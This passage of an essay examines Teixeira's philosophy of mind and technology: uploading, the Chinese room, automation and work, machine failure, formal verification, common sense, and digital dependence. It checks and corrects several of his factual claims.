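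This is difficult for Teixeira because he accepts the first steps, such as the memory chips he foresees in the 2020 article. He evidently thinks that a person with such a chip would still be herself and the memories still hers, but he never says how many chips would be too many. *Slow Continuous Mind Uploading* takes the idea further. It concedes that sceptics are probably right about the standard methods, but suggests that people may already be uploading themselves slowly by relying on "smart" internet technologies until these become part of what realises their minds. This is very close to Teixeira's parabiosis with machines.

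The reply is weaker for Bethany, who wants to send her whole brain to the cloud. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people could survive gradual uploading, but says he would hesitate before an upload that destroyed his brain. Teixeira is also right that philosophers disagree. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers about teletransportation, in which a machine destroys a body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. In that survey, 38 per cent leaned towards calling it survival and 31 per cent towards calling it death. When the survey's organisers asked about uploading itself in 2020, about 54 per cent leaned towards death and 27 per cent towards survival.

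### The Chinese room

Teixeira had not always made life a condition of having a mind. In a 2009 interview with Ana Maria Guimarães Jorge, in *Como ler a filosofia da mente*, he compared the mind to a game of chess. He said the rules and strategies of chess do not reduce to the chemistry of the board, although the game needs some material to be played on. The comparison favours uploading, since players can move a game from a wooden board to a screen. But Teixeira called the functionalism of the 1970s exaggerated because it implied that his notebook computer could acquire a mind if it had the right software. He also objected to neuroscientists who seemed to think that only beings with brains like ours could think. He compared this to saying that only birds can fly, and that aeroplanes cannot because they are made of metal.

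His 2015 book, *O cérebro e o robô*, discusses the American philosopher John Searle, whose "Chinese room" is the best-known argument against thinking machines. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook that tells him which Chinese symbols to send out in answer to those that come in. People outside take him for a Chinese speaker, yet he understands none of the Chinese. Searle says a computer likewise handles symbols by rule, and its states are not about anything.

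According to Camargo, one of Teixeira's two replies starts from Searle's view that only a living brain can have intentionality and consciousness. Teixeira asks what life is, and agrees with Dennett that life is computable because DNA is binary. It should then be possible to build a replica of the human brain, and he asks why the replica would not have intentional states. He notes that Searle does not rule this out but thinks people are still very far from replicating living matter.

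DNA is digital in the sense that it consists of separate units, but it has four bases, so calling it binary is a minor mistake. The step from computing life to building a brain is a bigger problem. A computer can calculate what a stomach does without digesting anything, and Teixeira himself insisted in 2020 on the difference between a simulation and a replica.

His other reply draws on Wittgenstein's later view that words get their meaning from their use in shared practices, not from the mental states that accompany them. The man in the room has no part in the life in which people use Chinese to order soup or comfort a child. As Camargo reports it, Teixeira says that the man's symbols have no meaning because his language is private, which makes Searle's argument redundant. It would be better to call the man "cut off" than to call his language "private", since the people outside understand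 Chinese. But the reply is good. If the man fails to understand because he is cut off, the example doesn't show that a machine that took part in the practices would also fail. Teixeira doubted that opponents of artificial intelligence would accept this. They could say that a machine might take part in the practices and still experience nothing, which is a fair answer if meaning requires consciousness, as Searle believed.

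### Rat neurons and a change of mind

The book's most concrete case is the work of Kevin Warwick, a British engineer who grew neurons from rat foetuses in a dish and connected them through microelectrodes to a small robot, which sent them information about its surroundings. Researchers hoped to do the same with human neurons. Teixeira asks whether a robot with a brain identical to a human one would refute Searle, since it would keep the brain's causal powers and so might produce meaning.

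Warwick's robots do not undermine Searle's position, because his argument is about computers that run programs. He thought that brains produce minds through their biological powers, and a living brain in a metal body would have those powers. The robots also meet the condition that Teixeira set in 2020, since their neurons are alive. They do challenge the idea that anything people build must be mindless.

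So the 2020 article does not necessarily contradict the 2015 book. One can consistently hold that a mind needs life, that scientists might grow or build a living brain, and that a simulation on the internet would still be dead. The two works conflict if Teixeira meant in 2015 that running the right program is enough for life, because then an upload could be alive. It is unclear from Camargo's summary whether he did. In either case, Teixeira questioned a premise in 2015 and asserted it in 2020 in almost the same words, without answering his earlier doubts.

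The 2018 book takes an intermediate position. Teixeira says there that a conscious machine would cost about as much as the first crewed flight to the Moon, which makes it sound expensive but possible. He credits Descartes with the opposite view, that a robot could perform every human mental operation but would always be a "zombie", without consciousness. (Descartes actually thought that no machine could even hold an ordinary conversation.) Together with the remark about aeroplanes, this suggests that Teixeira became stricter about machine minds between 2009 and 2020, though the article is too brief to show why.

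### Rights for brains, bans on copies

Camargo reports that in the 2015 book Teixeira asks whether a "test-tube brain" grown from human neurons could be a person, and whether it could have civil rights and political citizenship. He also asks whether the law should ban digital copies of people, as it came to ban human cloning. Camargo doesn't mention an answer to either question.

His later work suggests part of one. In 2018 he wrote that nobody would mourn a zombie robot destroyed in battle, but that people might doubt their right to send a conscious one. On this view, consciousness creates the obligation. If consciousness also depends on life, as he said in 2020, a dish of human neurons deserves more concern than any supercomputer. But life is only a necessary condition. Skin cells in a dish are alive and have no rights, and Warwick's cultures contained tens of thousands of neurons, compared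 with about 86 billion in a human brain. For a larger culture, whether it could suffer would be a more urgent question than citizenship, which would matter only if the culture became capable of voting.

The comparison with cloning is weaker than it looks. A clone would be a baby with someone else's genes and a life of its own, and one reason for banning cloning is that the procedure could injure the child. A digital copy would have an adult's memories and might claim that person's savings and spouse. If Teixeira was right in 2020, the copy would be an image and nobody could wrong it, so a ban would have to protect living people, for instance from fraud or from companies that sell imitations of the dead. If Chalmers is right, the copy would be conscious and have some rights, which might be a reason not to make one and would also be a reason not to delete one that already exists.

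## Superhuman machines and the limits of technology

The singularity is the supposed moment when machines overtake human intelligence and begin to design still more intelligent machines. Teixeira says little about it directly, but in his 2018 book, *O pesadelo de Descartes*, he asks whether technology can reach it when machines keep breaking down, nobody may be able to repair them, and investors have reasons to resist them.

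### Prophets and enemies of technology

Camargo reports that in the 2015 book, Teixeira asked whether the singularity could happen without conscious machines. Two years later, in a new preface to *O que é inteligência artificial*, he wrote that many technical and conceptual obstacles remained before a machine could equal human intelligence. If one ever surpassed it, people would have to rethink their place in the universe. They could look for something besides intelligence and consciousness that made them special, or accept their insignificance.

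In 2018 Teixeira criticised both the enemies of technology and those who expect the singularity, whom he called its "prophets". He wrote that young people in Silicon Valley have transferred a religious faith in salvation to technology. He argued that scholars who attack technology also tend to have a hidden religious motive, because they assume that humans are unique and therefore unsurpassable. He sided with neither camp and called the future "opaque".

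Teixeira's general objection to the optimists is that they rely on a doubtful induction. Science and technology have solved many problems at a growing pace, so people expect them to solve all future ones, including those that technology causes. His warning is fair, but it does not show where progress will stop.

### Intelligence in the network

In the same book, Teixeira says that a superhuman intelligence is already forming, though not inside a single machine. He calls it the "global connectome", after the word for all the connections between the neurons of a brain. It consists of the internet and the data people leave there.

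Teixeira argues that a machine that merely stores information is not intelligent, because the information is of no use to the machine itself. Living things have needs that make some information relevant to them. Artificial intelligence, he says, overcomes its lack of needs by relying on its users to show it what is relevant. Someone who searches for "angora" and clicks on the right cat teaches the search engine what an angora looks like. Human working memory is small, and the birth canal limits the size of the skull. The network has no such limit and can combine far more information, so Teixeira concludes that it is becoming much more intelligent than people.

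This conclusion is too quick, because most of the combinations that a larger memory allows are worthless, and clicks measure popularity better than truth. Teixeira himself complains later in the book that people accept whatever they read on the most visited links. Still, the idea suggests an answer to his 2015 question. A superhuman intelligence might not need to be conscious, but it would need conscious users, so it would be less independent than the machines of the singularity.

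Two passages in the book come close to describing language models, the programs that produce a chatbot's text by predicting what comes next. Teixeira discusses Google's neural translation system, which finds statistical relations between words without knowing what they refer to. He concludes that a machine can translate well without understanding either language. He also predicts that machines will learn from huge collections of text how people are likely to respond to particular words, and that this will be enough to simulate conversation. He expects users to attribute a personality to these machines, and some to fall in love with them or talk to imitations of dead relatives.

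He wrote this four years before the release of ChatGPT, and it was a good forecast, but he underestimated how much else the same method would do. Language models also write programs and solve mathematical problems, which he discusses as separate matters.

### Automation and work

Teixeira distinguishes automation from digitisation, and counts a process as automated only when people no longer take part in it. He describes a patient who wakes with a cough, orders a taxi through an app, checks in at a hospital and sees a doctor, who types the patient's answers into a computer. The patient then goes to a pharmacy, where a barcode will not scan and the cashier has to call a supervisor. Computers are involved at every stage, but people still operate them.

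Teixeira expected work to become scarce and fragmented, though not to disappear. Professionals would drive for Uber or rent out rooms to make up their income. He wrote that in the coming years half of the people able to work would never have an occupation. He cited a 2013 study from the Oxford Martin School, which he said found that 50 per cent of jobs worldwide could be automated within 20 years. The study actually estimated 47 per cent for the United States, and it considered what machines might be able to do, not what employers would choose to do.

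That difference matters because Teixeira himself insists that inventing a technology does not guarantee that people will adopt it. He also argues that overpopulation has made human labour so cheap that some employers have abandoned automation and "robotise" people instead, giving them repetitive tasks for very low pay. If he is right, people will keep many jobs that machines could do, and his forecast of lifelong unemployment is too high.

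He was more perceptive about which jobs were at risk. He thought university-educated workers such as lawyers, accountants and journalists were the most exposed, and expected computers to do most scientific research within decades. He thought people would keep jobs such as making hotel beds or moving furniture down staircases, because a robot that could do them would be too complex and expensive. Artificial intelligence has since advanced much faster in office work and research than in this kind of physical work.

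### Faults and attacks

Teixeira sees machine failure as the main obstacle to full automation. As machines become more complex and interconnected, they can fail in more ways. Engineers add more technology to prevent failures, but that technology can fail too, creating what he calls an endless spiral. He illustrates the problem with the shopping-centre employee who stands beside an automatic parking barrier to help drivers when it sticks.

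He also gives two examples from space. The Soviet probe Phobos 1 was lost in 1988 on its way to Mars after an error in its commands, which he attributes to some missing hyphens. A European rocket exploded in 1996 because of a programming error. (He says this happened within 40 minutes of launch, but it took about 40 seconds.)

A later event, the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, fits his spiral very well. The security company sent out a faulty update to software meant to protect Windows computers. The update crashed about 8.5 million of them, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, and technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand.

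But Teixeira gives no figures for his claim that breakdowns are growing exponentially, and complexity does not always make a system less reliable. Airliners have become far more complex since the 1970s, while fatal accidents per flight have fallen sharply. Backup systems and the investigation of every serious crash made this possible. Such measures cost money, so his argument works better as a warning about cheap and hasty automation than as a case for a limit on all technology.

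Deliberate attacks add to the danger. A dishonest supplier could hide an instruction in one of a computer's many chips, and hackers could take over millions of home computers and use them to overwhelm a website. Teixeira thought that an attack on a country's electricity, banks, communications and water could force it to surrender within hours. Hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, but staff restored it within hours by operating switches by hand. This suggests that countries can recover if they keep people who know how to work without computers.

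Some of his other claims about hackers are unreliable. He writes that the attacks of 11 September 2001 could hardly have happened without hackers breaking into the aircraft's navigation systems and air traffic control. No evidence supports this, and the hijackers flew the planes themselves.

### What Turing proved

Teixeira traces the problem of faults to Turing's proof from the 1930s. He concludes that programmers can find out whether a program works only by testing it. He also applies the proof to altered DNA.

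Turing proved the narrower claim that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. For one particular program, the answer may be easy to prove. For example, a program clearly stops if it starts at ten, subtracts one at each step and ends at zero. Proofs about useful programs are much longer but rely on the same principle.

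Teixeira's own example, seL4, shows this, although he misdescribes it as a program that checks other software for defects. It is a kernel, the central part of an operating system, which controls access to memory and hardware. Researchers proved mathematically that its code does what its specification requires. The work took about 20 person-years, so in 2018 he could reasonably have objected that such proofs were too expensive for most software.

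The cost of formal verification has since fallen. Anthropic (October 2026), in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, described a project in which its AI model Claude wrote computer-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. One result shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, whereas testing can only try some of those inputs.

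A program proved to have a stated property can still fail, because people may have stated the wrong property or made a false assumption about the world. The software that destroyed the European rocket had worked on an earlier, slower model. The new rocket's speed produced a number too large for the space the program had reserved for it. A proof that assumed the old speeds would not have prevented the failure. Teixeira is therefore right that engineers cannot foresee everything, though not because of Turing's theorem.

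### Programs nobody can repair

Teixeira says that computers already write most of the programs they use, and that people are losing the privilege of being the only ones who can create new machines. He expects that people will no longer understand what they depend on, and asks, "Who will repair the self-driving cars?" Believers in the singularity, by contrast, see machines that build machines as the start of rapid progress.

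His example is genetic programming, which imitates natural selection. A programmer describes a problem, and the computer generates many possible programs. It keeps those that perform best, makes random changes to them and repeats the process over many generations. The surviving program may work well even though no one can understand it.

Teixeira exaggerated how much code machines wrote in 2018, but his claim is now closer to the truth. By late 2026, artificial intelligence was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Unlike the product of genetic programming, this code is usually in ordinary programming languages that people can read, but its volume makes it difficult to keep up with. People cannot read the neural networks that write it as they would read a program, and these networks are now a better example of the opaque machine that worried him.

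Teixeira also mentions that machine-written code could spare people the labour of testing long programs by trial and error, and that future artificial intelligences might write security code that hackers could not penetrate. He does not say how these benefits fit with his fear of unintelligible programs. Verification offers a partial answer, because people can trust a program they have not read if a reliable checker has confirmed its proof. They still need to understand what has been proved, and somebody has to be able to act if it turns out to be the wrong property.

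This becomes harder if people lose their skills. Teixeira recalls that London taxi drivers once had to memorise more than 2,000 streets, and jokes about the weight of their hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. The real number is about 25,000, and a study published in 2000 did find that the back of the hippocampus was larger in these drivers than in other people. He expects satellite navigation to weaken the sense of direction and wonders whether other abilities will follow, including those needed to repair complicated machines. His worry is reasonable, although the study shows what practice can do and does not measure what happens to people who let a device navigate for them.

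### Common sense and contradiction

The next obstacle is common sense, which people use when something unexpected interrupts a routine. A robot would need to know without being told that it cannot send an e-mail to Bach. Teixeira also imagines a snack bar where every employee can cut bread, cook and wait at tables. Baxter, an industrial robot that workers train by moving its arms, could learn each task but would not know when to switch between them. (He foresaw a brilliant future for Baxter's manufacturer, Rethink Robotics, which closed in the year the book came out.)

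He explains the difficulty through logic. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose a robot accepts both "the door is open" and "the door is not open". The first statement implies "the door is open or Bach is alive". Since the door is not open, the robot must conclude that Bach is alive. A paraconsistent logic tolerates contradictions by blocking such inferences. Teixeira thinks common sense must work like this, because people see the earth as flat and also believe it is round. He does not see how machines that use binary code and classical logic could reproduce common sense, but he ends by calling this a great challenge for the coming decades rather than an impossibility.

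The argument confuses the code in which a computer stores information with the logic it uses to reason. A program can give each statement two binary digits, one recording whether there is evidence for it and the other whether there is evidence against it:

| Digits | Evidence about the statement |
|---|---|
| 10 | only for |
| 01 | only against |
| 11 | both for and against |
| 00 | none |

If the entry for "the door is open" is 11, the program has recorded a contradiction, but the entry for "Bach is alive" does not change. An ordinary binary computer can therefore run a paraconsistent logic. Teixeira should have expected this, since he says earlier in the book that a sufficiently powerful digital machine can imitate any other and simulate a neural network.

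His examples are not really contradictions either. The earth can look flat and be round. In another example, a robot in a burning building must either retreat and wait for help or run through the flames to a window. These are alternatives, and a program can compare their risks. Teixeira gives a better example in his 2020 article on the philosophy of mind, where he argues that everyday psychology is paraconsistent. People think consciousness has no effect on the physical world, yet they believe it gives them ulcers. They keep using this contradictory theory because it is useful.

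The practical question is whether machines can cope with situations that nobody has spelled out for them. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures part of this ability with a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

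A program could hardly complete such long tasks without dealing with some unexpected difficulties and choosing what to do next, which Teixeira thought Baxter could not do. But most of METR's tasks involve software, so the results provide little evidence about physical tasks such as making beds. The 50% failure rate also supports his view that people still have to supervise machines.

### Technostructures and the forecast of stagnation

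Even a machine that works may not be widely adopted. Teixeira calls the linked industries, infrastructure and jobs built around one technology a "technostructure". The petrol car, for example, needs factories, suppliers, oil companies, roads, filling stations, insurers and traffic police. Driverless cars could turn private cars into a form of public transport and free so much parking space that urban land would lose value. He argues that investors will not willingly give up what they have put into the old system, and that trade unions will defend its jobs. Capitalism therefore accepts small improvements, such as ethanol fuel for existing cars, but resists new technologies such as artificial intelligence and robotics, which he calls hypertechnologies.

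From this he suggested that technology might stagnate for decades, because weak demand would give businesses little reason to raise productivity and they could make safer profits from minor innovations.

So far the opposite has happened with artificial intelligence. Fortune (October 2026) reported in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* that Amazon planned about $220 billion in capital spending that year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These large technology companies were not protecting oil wells or car factories. Teixeira's argument applies to owners who would lose more from a new technology than they would gain, but it doesn't account for rivals who have nothing invested in the old one.

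His idea explains some things better than his forecast suggests. Artificial intelligence spread quickly partly because people could use it through the telephones, computers and internet connections they already had, without dismantling much. Robots and driverless cars require more changes to the physical world, so existing structures are likely to delay them most.

Heavy investment can also end abruptly. Reuters (November 2026), in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, described investors' worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. A slump would not confirm Teixeira's explanation, because it would result from too much investment in a new technology, and he predicted too little.

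### Dependence without a master

Teixeira fears dependence on machines much more than an intelligence that turns against people. If household devices connected to the internet failed one after another, he writes, the breakdown would resemble a surreal revolt of the machines. He disagrees with the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who, in Teixeira's account, thought that people had lost control of technology. Teixeira says that they have not lost control but "are at its mercy".

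This leaves out the danger of a working machine with a badly chosen goal. Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* appears in Teixeira's bibliography, argues that such a machine, if very capable, could do great harm without hating anyone. Teixeira's remedies for faults would not be enough against it, because it would be working as designed.

He comes closer to this problem when he discusses responsibility. A robot may combine what it has learned into behaviour that its manufacturer did not foresee. Blaming the robot makes no sense because it is not a moral agent, but blaming the manufacturer may seem unfair. Teixeira fears a legal and ethical vacuum. The gap is smaller than this implies, since the law already makes people pay for harm done by their animals or by defective products, which are not moral agents either. The harder task is dividing responsibility among the manufacturer, the owner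 and the user.

Teixeira's example is the death of Joshua Brown in 2016, when a Tesla on automatic steering drove under a trailer. Teixeira calls Brown a test pilot in an autonomous car, but Brown owned the car, and the system required him to supervise it. American investigators concluded that he had relied on the system too much and that its design had allowed him to. The accident is therefore better evidence for Teixeira's warning about dependence than for a vacuum of responsibility.

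People also depend on those who own the technology. Teixeira calls it "digital totalitarianism" when states and companies collect everyone's data, predict what people will do and influence their choices. Nobody needs to use force, because it has become almost impossible to work, pay taxes or park in parts of São Paulo without a smartphone. He considers Estonia's digital identity card, which gives access to public services, both an impressive experiment and a risk. A government could punish offenders by cancelling their cards, which would cut them off from health care.

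"Totalitarianism" is a strong word for a system that includes rival companies, elections and courts. Teixeira calls the situation irreversible because the use of digital technology has been irreversible so far, which is the kind of induction he criticises the optimists for. He also predicted that European data protection law could never be strict. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, and in 2023 the Irish regulator used it to fine Meta €1.2 billion. The fine did not end data collection, but it shows that governments can still impose some limits.

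### Technological education

Teixeira's remedy is to teach people how to live with machines. He says schools treat this as a by-product of other subjects and leave people to guess from confusing manuals. He wants children to learn the logic of programming, which he considers as important as reading and writing, so that they can alter machines as well as use them. He also wants them to learn to deal with faults and to limit their time online. Teixeira writes that giving a child a computer with internet access and no preparation is as reckless as asking someone who has never sat behind a wheel to drive.

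Teixeira recommends learning to program partly as protection against unemployment. This advice was already odd from someone who believed that computers wrote most of their own programs, and it has become weaker as artificial intelligence has taken over more coding. His other reason, which has lasted better, is that people who know how programs work are more likely to notice when a machine is wrong and to ask for evidence that it is safe.

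He also wants schools to concentrate on skills he says machines lack, such as negotiating and reading between the lines. Language models can now do both to some extent, at least in writing. His more unusual suggestions are that pupils visit hospitals, attend a few funerals and spend a week in a wheelchair, so that they learn to cope with loss and understand other people. These proposals do not depend on people outperforming machines.

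This kind of education could reduce everyday dependence, but it would not equip one person to repair a power grid or check millions of lines of code. For that, societies would have to pay for specialists, backup systems and staff who can still do the work by hand.
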